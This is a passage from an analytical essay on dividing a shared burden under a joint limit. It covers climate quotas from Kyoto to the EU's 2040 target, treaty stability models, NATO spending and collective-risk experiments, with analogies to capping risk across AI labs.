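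The evidence for that €44 is weak. Boucekkine and colleagues fitted six parameters to four equations and a single year of data, and they don't claim theirs is the only set that fits. When they reduce the parameter for Flanders' dependence on Wallonia from 0.026 to 0.002, national revenue no longer rises steadily as the weights shift toward Wallonia. The barrel would then bring Flanders only about €3, less than it cost. They conclude that no simple theorem exists for dividing such a burden efficiently, because the regulator has to know how the regions affect each other as well as how efficient each one is.

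Even with equal weights, the result depends on how payoffs are measured. The model measures each region's payoff as revenue per worker, and under a cap of 200 million barrels, equal weights reduce Wallonia's energy use by 14 percent and Flanders' by 26 percent. If payoffs were total revenue instead, both regions would cut by about 22 percent. The results differ because Flanders has more than twice as many workers. This is the comparability problem again, and both measures are ordinary economic statistics that a government might use without questioning them.

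### Reaching the best total with weights

When the parties affect one another, unequal shadow prices may give a higher combined payoff than equal ones. In the version of the two-lab example where lab 1's speed hurt lab 2, giving lab 2 twice lab 1's weight leads to (6, 4), the split with the highest combined payoff. Tidball and Zaccour (2005) show a similar result in *An environmental game with coupling constraints*. When the players in their game pool their individual environmental limits into one, some normalized equilibrium produces the same outcome as full cooperation.

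A regulator with the right weights could therefore let the parties act selfishly and still get the cooperative result, though not in every game. In the Belgian model with a cap of 200 million barrels, total revenue would be highest if Wallonia used more energy than it would choose to buy even without a cap. The regulator can ration energy with weights, but would need a subsidy to get a region to use more than it wants.

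### How weights become quotas

In *A robust meta-game for climate negotiations*, Babonneau, Haurie and Vielle (2013) divide the world into eleven groups of countries that share a cumulative emissions budget for 2010 to 2050, chosen to keep warming below 2°C. Each group decides how many emission permits to supply to an international market. Its payoff depends on what it earns or spends on permits, changes in the prices of its exports and imports, and the damage from emissions. Babonneau and colleagues impose the common budget instead of estimating the damage to each group, and they interpret the resulting shadow prices as the damage that one more ton of emissions would do.

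Babonneau and colleagues show that the game's normalized equilibria correspond to the equilibria of games in which every group has a fixed share of the budget. In the two-lab example, if lab 1 has a quota of 6 and lab 2 a quota of 4, each lab runs at its quota, and their shadow prices are 4 and 2. A joint limit of 10 with weights in the ratio 1 to 2 gives the same speeds and prices. For any other pair of quotas that restricts both labs, the reciprocals of the two shadow prices likewise give the weights.

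Negotiators who choose weights are therefore choosing quotas. This makes the weights easier to understand, but they are still contentious. A group of countries that asks for a heavier weight because of its special circumstances is asking the others to give up part of their share of the budget.

### Equal losses and unequal quotas

Among all the possible splits, Babonneau and colleagues choose the one that makes the largest welfare loss as small as possible, measured as a percentage of household consumption. The losses come out balanced across the 11 groups, at no more than 1.8 percent of discounted household consumption. ("Discounted" means that losses and consumption further in the future count for less.)

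Quotas have to differ widely between groups if each is to bear an equal loss. *Meta-Modeling to Assess the Possible Future of Paris Agreement* (Babonneau, Bernard and colleagues, 2017) divides 803 billion tons of carbon dioxide for 2015 to 2050 among eight groups. It compares an equal-loss split with a formula that weights existing emissions at 70 percent (grandfathering) and population at 30 percent. World emissions follow the same path under both.

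| Group | Share by formula | Loss by formula | Share for equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.9% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| European Union | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Other developed countries | 7.6% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Russia | 4.0% | 15.8% | 9.9% |
| China | 26.3% | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| India | 11.1% | gains 6.0% | 4.0% |
| OPEC | 7.9% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| Other developing countries | 23.8% | 1.4% | 21.8% |

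With the quotas in the last column, every group loses 1.7 percent, the same as the world as a whole under the formula. Each group's own emission cuts cost it the same as before. Because the groups can trade permits, the market determines who cuts emissions, and the quotas only change who pays. The European Union's equal-loss quota would cover only about three years of emissions at its 2015 rate, so the EU would have to buy most of its permits. Russia and OPEC would be large sellers.

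Babonneau and colleagues call this rule Rawlsian, but it protects whoever would lose the largest percentage, not whoever is poorest. Russia and the oil exporters receive more than a third of the budget, largely as compensation for fuel they can no longer sell. India goes from a gain of 6 percent to a loss of 1.7 percent, although its total household consumption in 2015 was, in the model, a tenth of the American figure. The rule takes each group's income in a world without climate policy as the baseline, so a group that would have earned a lot from fossil fuels has a claim to compensation for giving them up. This is much easier to defend as a way to get everyone to sign than as a just way to divide the budget.

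If the groups can also decide when to use their permits, the common loss falls to 1.3 percent, and making all the decisions jointly would hardly reduce it further. In this model, selfish behavior therefore does the world very little harm as long as every country stays within the budget.

The 2013 paper describes its agreement as self-enforcing, but this seems to mean only that no group gains by changing its supply of permits once it has accepted its share. It doesn't rule out a group leaving the agreement. *From COP21 pledges to a fair 2°C pathway* (Babonneau, Haurie and Vielle, 2018) examines that possibility. When every group takes part and losses are equal, each group loses 0.8 percent of household consumption, less than in the earlier papers. If only the G20 countries take part and the rest adopt no climate policy, the members' losses triple. Without China, the G20 could not keep warming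 below 2°C at any price the model allows.

### Adding up AI risk

A joint limit on AI developers would raise many of the same problems. Any argument over the weight assigned to each lab would amount to an argument over quotas. A careful lab might even gain, as firm 2 does on the river, if its rivals had to slow down and it picked up their customers. Labs outside the agreement would use up part of the limit, so members would have to make larger cuts.

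But climate negotiators start with a common unit, because a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. Total warming depends mostly on how many tons everyone emits, and governments can estimate those tons from the fuel their countries burn. The river authority has to convert each firm's output into pollution at a particular place, but it has the conversion factors and a monitoring station to check the result.

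AI risk has no agreed unit. The 1.5 percentage points that each lab added in the opening example were an assumption, and so far any such figure would have to be someone's judgment. Two careful people could estimate the same lab's risk and differ by a factor of ten.

A much smaller error is enough to completely change how the burden is divided. Suppose the river authority believed firm 3's output was half as polluting as it really is. At equal shadow prices, firm 3 would then produce 31.1 instead of 2.7, and firm 1 would have to cut its output from 21.1 to 5.7. Actual pollution at the first station would be 164, well over the limit. The authority would at least discover this at the next measurement and could correct its figures. An AI regulator has no comparable measurement. Safety tests and near misses provide some warning, but nobody knows how to calculate the total risk from them, and the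 clearest evidence that the total was too high might be a catastrophe.

It isn't even clear that the labs' risks can be added. If two labs' models shared a dangerous flaw, stopping one lab might barely reduce the chance of disaster. If one lab published a safety method that the others adopted, its work would lower their risk as well as its own. A lab's contribution to the total would then depend on what the other labs were doing, so it couldn't be a fixed number like firm 3's 4.125.

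A regulator could limit something it can count, such as the computing power labs use for training. The equivalent on the river would be a cap on total output instead of pollution. Firm 2 would get no credit for polluting less than a third as much per unit of output as firm 3, and firm 3 would gain nothing by cleaning up. Similarly, a lab that made its training runs twice as safe would not be allowed any more of them. The regulator could offer extra compute for proven safety measures, but it would then have to decide how much compute each measure would earn, and every lab would have a stake in that decision.

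## How governments divided emission cuts

At Kyoto in December 1997, the fifteen countries then in the European Union agreed to cut their combined emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of 8 percent below the 1990 level over 2008–2012. They could divide the cut among themselves however they liked. In June 1998, after what European Voice (1998) called "marathon talks", their environment ministers agreed on a target for each country, ranging from a 28 percent cut for Luxembourg to a 27 percent increase for Portugal.

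### One target for fifteen countries

The ministers were revising a provisional deal from March 1997, when the EU was still offering a cut of 15 percent. The national targets in that deal added up to only about 10 percent, and the ministers had left the rest unassigned. The table gives both sets of targets for ten of the countries.

| Country | March 1997 | June 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | −30% | −28% |
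| Germany | −25% | −21% |
| Denmark | −25% | −21% |
| Austria | −25% | −13% |
| United Kingdom | −10% | −12.5% |
| Netherlands | −10% | −6% |
| France | 0% | 0% |
| Spain | +17% | +15% |
| Greece | +30% | +25% |
| Portugal | +40% | +27% |

After Kyoto, the countries with the largest cuts argued that the cuts should be divided again because the total had changed. European Voice described the Netherlands as by far the most vocal of these "revisionist" states, and the all-night meeting that settled the new division as extremely bad-tempered. The Dutch cut fell from 10 percent to 6, and Austria's fell by almost half. To keep the total cut at 8 percent, the countries that had been allowed to increase their emissions had to accept smaller increases, and Britain accepted a larger cut than before.

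Much of the EU's burden under the Kyoto Protocol went to Germany and Britain, which were already cutting emissions for other reasons. German emissions had been falling since reunification, as East German factories closed, and British power companies were replacing coal with cheaper gas. The two countries promised cuts that roughly equaled the EU's entire net cut in tons, while the other thirteen targets more or less canceled each other out. The European Commission's *Kyoto Protocol* page describes the targets as tailored to each country's relative wealth. That fits Portugal and Greece, but it doesn't explain why Germany had to cut by 21 percent and France didn't have to cut at all. France already got most of its electricity from nuclear plants and had little coal to give up.

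Negotiators had started from a calculation called the Triptych approach. Phylipsen and Blok (2013), in *European experiences with burden sharing in climate change*, explain how they and their colleagues developed it for the Dutch government. Countries were using three arguments to ask for lenient treatment: that they had a lot of heavy industry, that they depended on coal, or that they were poor and needed to grow. The method splits each country's emissions into three parts to match, and applies one rule to each part in every country:

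- For power stations, it assumes slower growth in electricity demand, sets minimum shares for renewables and for plants that supply both heat and power, and caps the shares of coal and oil. Each country's own plans for nuclear power stand.
- Heavy industry has to become more efficient by the same percentage each year everywhere, so a country isn't penalized for making steel.
- Emissions per person from everything else, such as homes, transport and farms, converge on a common level by 2030. If that level were 3 tons, a country at 6 tons in 1990 would get 4.5 for 2010, halfway there, and a country at 2 tons would get 2.5.

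A country's suggested total is the sum of the three parts, and the country can meet it in any way it likes. The rule for heavy industry gave no credit to countries whose factories were already efficient, because the researchers lacked the data to compare their efficiency. Similarly, a regulator who asked every AI lab for the same percentage improvement in safety would give the most careful lab no credit for the precautions it already takes.

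Phylipsen and Blok think the talks around the formula mattered as much as the formula. At one workshop, negotiators anonymously wrote down what they thought each country should contribute, then saw what the others expected of them. Most countries believed their own circumstances entitled them to more room to emit, so none were left to accept less. The Dutch, who held the EU presidency, then bargained with each government separately. Phylipsen and Blok developed the formula themselves, but they also report where it had less effect. Policymakers in Canada and China considered similar analyses for dividing national targets among regions, but did not involve the regions' negotiators, and the resulting shares reflected the regions' political power.

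The fifteen countries beat their joint target, with an average cut of nearly 12 percent, though the recession after 2008 helped.

### The 2030 targets and the undivided 2040 target

Power stations and large factories in the EU now buy and sell emission permits in a common market. Governments remain responsible for domestic transport, buildings, agriculture, small industry and waste, which according to the European Commission produce almost 60 percent of EU emissions. The Effort Sharing Regulation requires a joint cut of 40 percent in these sectors from 2005 levels by 2030. National targets range from 10 to 50 percent and depend mainly on GDP per person. Clean Energy Wire's *Climate obligations under EU effort sharing scheme* lists targets of 50 percent for Germany and Denmark, 48 percent for the Netherlands and 16.7 percent for Croatia.

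The first version, adopted in 2018, set national cuts ranging from 0 to 40 percent. ESG Today's *EU Lawmakers Vote to Require all Member States to Cut Emissions* notes that the tighter joint target required every member state to cut for the first time. The formula still left room for bargaining. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, noted that special provisions had given Ireland a low earlier target for the country with the EU's second-highest GDP per person. Ireland had an argument for a lower target, since the profits of foreign companies inflate its GDP.

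A country that emits too much can buy unused allowances from another member state. If it doesn't, it must make up the excess later, plus 8 percent. The European Commission will check compliance in 2027 and 2032. Table.Media's *Effort sharing* (2026) reported in May that Germany's Council of Experts on Climate Change expected the country to miss its targets by more than previously thought, which could be expensive for a future government. Germany may also find few sellers. The Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026) projects that member states will together cut emissions by about 38.5 percent, slightly short of the 40 percent target.

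The EU has set a total emission cut for 2040 but has not divided it among member states. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1119* (2026) requires net emissions 90 percent below the 1990 level, and up to 5 percentage points may come from credits for cuts outside the EU. Its only guidance on national shares is that they should reflect "cost efficiency and solidarity" and take national circumstances into account, a standard that almost any division could be said to meet. A Council of the EU document includes questions about how the 90 percent will be split among member states and what allowance there will be for Belgium's chemical, cement and steel industries.

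As of October 30, 2026, the EU still had no post-2030 target for the effort-sharing sectors, so it had no overall cut to divide among countries, according to *Treibhausgasminderung in der EU* (2026), a statement by the German energy law institute Stiftung Umweltenergierecht. The Commission had planned to make proposals in the last quarter of 2026. One difficulty is that a 90 percent cut leaves little room to give any country a lenient target. In 1998, the EU could let Portugal's emissions grow by a quarter because other countries still had plenty to cut.

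The choice of which emissions to count will also affect who pays. Öko-Institut's *National targets post 2030* considers limiting national targets to emissions that no permit market covers. Agriculture would then account for 73 percent of the emissions under the targets by 2040, and the institute argues that this would call for a different formula. Stiftung Umweltenergierecht mentions the alternative of letting each member state name its own contribution to the joint target, as countries do under the Paris Agreement.

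### From Kyoto's fixed shares to Paris pledges

The Kyoto Protocol gave each developed country a fixed, legally binding emissions target and gave developing countries none. European Voice listed cuts of 7 percent for the United States and 6 percent for Canada and Japan, no change for Russia and Ukraine, and increases of 8 percent for Australia and 10 percent for Iceland. Negotiators set these targets by bargaining, without an agreed formula to start from.

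The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Before the Kyoto negotiations, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Canada ratified it, but its emissions rose far above its target. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would withdraw, and its environment minister put the cost of staying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly for buying other countries' allowances. Under the protocol, a country that missed its target would lose 1.3 tons from its next allowance for every excess ton. But countries negotiated their next allowances themselves and could leave with a year's notice, so a country unwilling to accept the penalty could avoid it.

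Russia and Ukraine, by contrast, promised to stay at 1990 levels when their emissions were already far below them, because their industries had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. This gave them billions of tons of spare allowances, which they could sell to countries that had missed their targets. Critics called these allowances "hot air" because a buyer could use them to meet its target without anyone cutting emissions. But the surplus also gave Russia a reason to join. Without the United States, the treaty could not take effect until Russia ratified it. Russia did so in 2004, after the EU had also agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

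Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country decides its own contribution. It must submit a pledge every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet that pledge. Almost every country joined on these terms. The United States has since left twice, most recently in January 2026.

The pledges fall well short of the common goal. For warming to pass 1.5°C only temporarily and come back down by 2100, world emissions would have to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, reproduced in part in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The new pledges, from about two-thirds of countries, would reduce emissions by 11 to 15 percent if every country fulfilled its pledge. Emissions in 2035 would then be 16 billion tons a year above that path and 6 billion tons above the path to staying below 2°C.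 Total emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tons. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported that the pledges point to 2.6°C of warming this century.

The Paris Agreement contains no formula for dividing the missing 16 billion tons of cuts among governments, so each government can call its own pledge fair.

### Four principles and three countries

Most proposals for fair shares start from one of four principles, or a mixture of them:

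- Equal per person: everyone in the world has the same right to emit.
- Ability to pay: richer countries bear more of the cost.
- Past responsibility: countries that caused more of the warming so far do more to stop it.
- Existing use, also called grandfathering: shares follow current emissions, so everybody cuts by the same percentage.

The table gives a rough calculation of how much each country's cut depends on the rule chosen, supposing the world cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45 percent. The United States produces about 13 percent of those emissions today, China 32 percent and India 8.5 percent. In the same order, their shares of all emissions since 1850 are roughly 24, 15 and 3.5 percent, their shares of world GDP 26, 17 and 3.5 percent, and their shares of world population 4, 17 and 18 percent. The past-responsibility rule divides the cut in proportion to emissions since 1850,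 and the ability-to-pay rule divides it in proportion to GDP. The equal-per-person rule instead divides the emissions still allowed after the cut in proportion to population.

| Principle | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing use | 45% cut | 45% cut | 45% cut |
| Past responsibility | 83% cut | 21% cut | 19% cut |
| Ability to pay | 90% cut | 24% cut | 19% cut |
| Equal per person | 83% cut | 71% cut | 16% increase |

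China's cut is more than three times as large under equal rights per person as under past responsibility, although people often say both principles favor developing countries. The cuts also depend on how GDP is measured. If it is adjusted for what money buys in each country, the American share of the world total drops to about 15 percent and India's rises to about 8 percent. Under ability to pay, the American cut then falls from 90 percent to 52 percent, and India's rises from 19 percent to 42 percent. This is the same comparability problem as in the two-lab example, but with much larger sums at stake.

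In *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025) made the full version of this calculation, varying scientific assumptions and global strategies as well as principles of fairness. The choice of principle substantially affects a country's allowance in the short run, but the temperature target and the treatment of gases other than carbon dioxide matter more in the longer run. Some countries could not realistically cut as much at home as their fair share required, so they would have to pay for cuts abroad. Dekker and colleagues put these payments at between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion in 2030, and negotiators who agreed completely on the science could still disagree by trillions of dollars.

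An allowance that sounds fair can also impose a large loss on a particular country. ORDECSYS's *Fair Burden Sharing* describes an older model in which equal emission rights per person would reduce Russia's welfare by 13.65 percent, far more than if the cuts were divided so that all countries had equal losses.

Few philosophers defend existing use as a fair basis for dividing cuts, but governments apply it whenever they ask for equal percentage cuts from a recent base year. This method needs little data and requires only gradual change from the heaviest emitters, but it also preserves their advantage. If a regulator cut every AI lab's computing power by the same percentage, a lab with ten times as much as its rival would still have ten times as much afterward. The rule would make no allowance for any plans the rival might have had to catch up.

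### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

Countries can leave a treaty even if it divides emission cuts fairly. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Such a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that a stable treaty can have many members only when cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve on their own.

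A simple model of this kind has ten identical countries. Each unit of emission cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so in a treaty with k members, each cuts k units.

| Members | Cut by each member | Total cut | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
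|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

With all ten countries in the treaty, each gets a payoff of 50. If one leaves, the other nine reduce their cuts from 10 units to 9 each, and the total falls from 100 to 82. The country that left loses 18 units of benefit but saves 49.5 in costs, so its payoff rises to 81.5. The others have the same reason to leave. Even a treaty of four is unstable, because a member can raise its payoff from 14 to 15.5 by leaving. A treaty of three is stable because leaving no longer brings any gain, and the stable size would still be three if there were a hundred countries.

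Nobody would believe the remaining members if they threatened to stop cutting emissions altogether when a country left, because nine countries would get 41.5 each by carrying on and 9.5 each by stopping.

Barrett later studied "consensus treaties", which ask less of everyone. Suppose all ten countries promise to cut only 2 units. Each gets 18, and a country that goes back to 1 unit gains only 0.5. If even one other country responds by doing the same, the first is worse off than before. Every country does better under this shallow treaty than under the three-member one, though it achieves only a fifth of the full treaty's cuts.

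Kyoto and Paris roughly match these two outcomes. Kyoto set fixed cuts for a limited group of countries and lost two important members, while Paris includes almost every country and lets each set its own target. The EU's burden-sharing agreement is not a real counterexample, because its members were not relying on a self-enforcing treaty. They had a common court, and Phylipsen and Blok also stress the EU's existing institutions and shared finances. A government that abandoned its emissions target would still have had to deal with the same partners on every other issue.

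### Penalties and payments

Countries without a common court can still penalize members that leave a treaty. In the ten-country model, a penalty above 31.5 would keep every member in the full treaty. William Nordhaus proposed such a penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from all other countries. He found that without penalties, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable, but quite small tariffs could hold a large coalition together. The tariffs worked less well at high carbon prices, because staying out then saves a country more. Nordhaus's model also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs, though a large trading power might well do so.

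Paying a country to join works only if the payers themselves have a reason to stay. In the model, the three members could pay a fourth country 1.5 to join, and each would end up with 13.5 instead of 11.5. But any one of the three could then get 15.5 by leaving.

Some countries had reason to bear the cost of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. An American government study estimated that the benefits to the United States would far exceed its costs even if it acted alone, largely by preventing skin cancers. Developing countries, which used little of these chemicals but expected to use much more, had less to gain and feared paying for expensive substitutes.

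The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to cut ozone-depleting chemicals and, from 1990, a Multilateral Fund. Richer countries contribute according to the scale that sets their United Nations dues, so the fund divides its costs by ability to pay. It covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning what a factory spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would have lost suppliers and customers as well as support from the fund.

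The fund and the trade restrictions applied at the same time, so it is difficult to say how much of the credit belongs to each. But the fund has received only a few billion dollars in more than three decades, while Dekker and colleagues' lowest estimate for climate payments is $500 billion in a single year.

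## Free-riding in alliances and in experiments

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 commits NATO members to defend one another but lets each decide how much to spend on its own forces. By the 1960s many people thought the United States was paying more than its share. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that national interests could explain the imbalance without any difference in the members' sense of duty.

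### Why the keener party pays

Suppose two parties benefit from their total safety spending, G. It is worth 10 ln G to party 1 and 6 ln G to party 2, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Each party pays 1 for every unit it provides. An extra unit is worth 10/G to party 1, so party 1 would provide 10 units if it were alone. Party 2 would provide 6 if it were alone.

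When both parties act, party 1 still provides 10 units and party 2 provides none, because another unit would be worth only 0.6 to party 2, less than it costs. An extra unit is worth 16/G to the two parties together, so the best total is 16, which is 6 more than they provide. Party 1 bears the whole cost. Its payoff is 13.0 and party 2's is 13.8, so if we can compare the two figures, the party that cares less about safety does better.

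Party 1 would do better if it could commit to providing nothing. Party 2 would then provide 6 units, and party 1 would get 17.9 without providing any. But party 2 has no reason to believe such a threat, because with only 6 units in place party 1 would want to add 4 more. Olson and Zeckhauser think small allies often have the stronger bargaining position because a large country that withholds its forces hurts itself most.

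Both parties can gain if they split the cost of extra units. Suppose party 1 provides the first 10 units as before, and the two divide the cost of any further units in the ratio 10 to 6. Party 1 then pays 0.625 for each further unit and party 2 pays 0.375, and both want the total to rise to 16. At that total, party 1's payoff is 14.0 and party 2's is 14.4. But if they split the cost of all 16 units in that ratio, party 2's payoff is only 10.6, and it would rather keep free-riding.

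The extreme result that Party 2 contributes nothing depends on the assumption that a country's desire for more defense does not fall as it spends more. Without that assumption, Olson and Zeckhauser find that the smaller ally contributes something, but still less than in proportion to its size.

### NATO in the 1960s

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked fourteen NATO members by their national product in 1964 and by the percentage of it they spent on defense. The United States, the largest, spent 9.0 percent, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7 percent. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

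With so few countries, a single one can change the result substantially. The correlation falls to 0.36 without the United States and rises to 0.73 without Portugal. Portugal was the second-smallest member but spent 7.7 percent, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

The better evidence comes from NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots, because members paid for those by negotiated percentages. In the 1960 figures that Olson and Zeckhauser use, the United States had 63 percent of the members' combined national income and 74 percent of their military budgets, but it paid only 37 percent of the cost of this infrastructure. The same countries divided defense costs quite differently when they split the cost of every addition than when each paid for what it chose to provide. The comparison is imperfect because the depots and pipelines were in continental Europe and eventually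 became the property of their host countries.

Olson and Zeckhauser also describe an exception. In a war for survival, a country may want so much defense that it doesn't cut its own effort when an ally helps. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew.

### When defense also has private benefits

*On the Economic Theory of Alliances* (1975) argues that some defense spending is an impure public good because a country can keep part of the benefit for itself. Portugal's army in Angola, for example, mostly served Portugal. A nuclear deterrent can protect every ally at once, but a tank division guarding one border can't guard another. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that the link between a member's size and its burden had weakened after the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely less on immediate nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces.

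A private benefit can even reverse which party contributes. If each unit party 2 provides is worth an extra 0.5 to party 2 alone, party 2 now wants a total of 12 units. That is more than the 10 that party 1 wants, so party 2 provides all 12 and party 1 provides nothing.

An AI lab's safety work has a similar mix of private and shared benefits. Customers prefer a model that reliably follows instructions, so a lab has reason to pay for some of this work whatever its rivals do. Slowing down gives the lab far fewer benefits that its rivals don't share, so free-riding is likely to be worse.

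### From 2 percent to 5 percent

In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 2 percent of GDP on defense. The pledge gave each member a share of the burden but set no penalty for falling short. Three of 27 members spent that much in 2014 and seven of 29 in 2022, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). After inflation, spending by the European members and Canada rose 33 percent over those eight years, then 54 percent in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The pledge applied in both periods, so fear of Russia and pressure from Washington probably raised spending more than the pledge did.

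In March 2026 NATO (2026) announced that every member had reported spending at least 2 percent of GDP in 2025. DW reported that ten of them had filed figures between 2.00 and 2.05 percent. By July, NATO had replaced the members' planned figures with official spending data, which showed that three of the ten had missed the target. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) gives the revised figures as 1.86 percent for Czechia, 1.57 for Slovenia and 1.48 for Albania. A regulator that relied on labs' own reports of their safety spending could expect the same clustering just above the required minimum.

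NATO members agreed on a higher target at their 2025 summit in The Hague. By 2035 they are to spend 5 percent of GDP, with at least 3.5 percent of GDP going to core defense and up to 1.5 percent to related needs such as protecting infrastructure. Members must submit annual plans showing how they will reach the core target (NATO, 2026). Spain negotiated an exemption. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) forecast that five members would reach 3.5 percent for core defense in 2026 and that 17 would reach 1.5 percent for related spending.

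Those five are Lithuania at 5.33 percent, Estonia at 5.11, Latvia at 4.92, Poland at 4.68 and Greece at 3.65. The United States spends about 3.2 percent, down from 3.71 percent in 2014, according to The National (2026). The heaviest spenders relative to income are no longer the largest members. Lithuania's defense budget is well under 1 percent of the alliance's total and adds little to the common deterrent. If defense were a pure public good, Lithuania would have almost no reason to spend so much, but much of this money protects its own territory.

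The United States still spends the most in dollars. ICDS expects it to spend $850 billion in 2026, against $634 billion for all the other members combined. Their share of the total has risen from 30.3 percent in 2021 to 42.7 percent. The United States produces roughly half of the alliance's combined GDP, so its 57 percent share of spending is not far above its share of output. American forces also have duties in Asia and elsewhere, so the $850 billion overstates what the country pays to defend its allies.

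NATO members still pay into its common funds, about €4.6 billion in 2025, under a formula based on national income, and the American share is about 14.9 percent. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made America's "annual NATO dues" conditional on other members' meeting their targets. CSIS thinks he may have meant these funds. If so, the condition applies to about €0.7 billion, roughly a thousandth of American military spending.

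### Groups that must reach a target

In the alliance model, every unit of spending helps a little, but with some dangers, a group that does slightly too little may be no safer than one that does nothing. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied this problem in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they lost all of it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version.

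If students split the target equally, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If a group pays nothing, its members keep an average of €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. At 10 percent, a group does better on average by paying nothing, and every group missed the target. At 90 percent, half the groups still missed it, although an equal split would have left their members with five times as much as they could expect to keep by paying nothing.

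Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues added inequality in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011). Their 240 students played in the same way with a 50 percent risk, but a computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In half the groups, it paid in €2 a round for every player. In the other half, it paid in €4 a round for three players, who had €28 each at the start of the fourth round, and nothing for the other three, who had €40 each. Players in some groups could also announce, twice during the game, how much they planned to pay, though these pledges were not binding.

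| Experiment | Starting position | Chance of loss after failure | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | Equal | 90% | 5 of 10 |
| Milinski and colleagues | Equal | 50% | 1 of 10 |
| Milinski and colleagues | Equal | 10% | 0 of 10 |
| Tavoni and colleagues | Equal | 50% | 5 of 10 |
| Tavoni and colleagues | Unequal | 50% | 2 of 10 |
| Tavoni and colleagues | Equal, with pledges | 50% | 7 of 10 |
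| Tavoni and colleagues | Unequal, with pledges | 50% | 6 of 10 |

Each version had only ten groups, so these differences are uncertain. If inequality had no effect, a drop at least as large as the one from five successes to two would still occur by chance about one time in six.

In the unequal groups, rich and poor players had conflicting interests over how much each should contribute. If everyone paid €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would finish with €26 and a poor one with €14. But a poor player would also average €14 if nobody paid any more, so the poor gained nothing from this plan unless the rich paid extra.

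In the groups that succeeded, the rich paid extra and started early. They contributed an average of €3.17 in the fourth round, compared with €2.06 for the rich in the groups that failed. Over the whole game, rich and poor players in the successful groups each contributed about €20, while in the failed groups the rich contributed €12.83 and the poor €18.17. The rich players chose how much to give, so we can't be sure that their early payments caused the success. In a questionnaire afterward, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more in the rounds they controlled.

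Other experiments suggest that the rich often don't take on the larger share. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated Milinski's game with starting amounts from €20 to €60, and the players with less money gave up a larger fraction of it. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also found that poorer players contributed a disproportionate amount. The rich players in Tavoni and colleagues' game were ahead because they had paid nothing while others paid, which may have made it harder for them to refuse the larger share. An AI lab that had built its lead by neglecting safety would be in a similar position if the other labs could prove it.

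### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players, unlike Milinski's students, don't know exactly how much their group must contribute. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten more that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and each member lost €15 if the group fell below the threshold. Before choosing, the students proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount.

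When the threshold was 150 chips, a group could reach it if each student gave 15. A student who gave only the ten cheap chips would save €5 but cause a loss of €15, so nobody could profit from free-riding on a group that would otherwise reach the threshold. When groups knew the threshold, 18 of 20 reached it, even though half of the 20 didn't know how large the loss would be. In each of the two groups that failed, one student contributed far less than promised.

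In the other 20 groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after the students had paid. Within that range, each additional €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Counting the €0.05, that is worth €0.20 to the student who contributes the chip and €2 to the whole group. Cooperation collapsed in these groups, which contributed fewer than 80 chips on average. Disaster was certain in 16 of them and at least 80 percent likely in the other four. The students proposed higher totals than those who knew the threshold, but most then contributed less than they had pledged.

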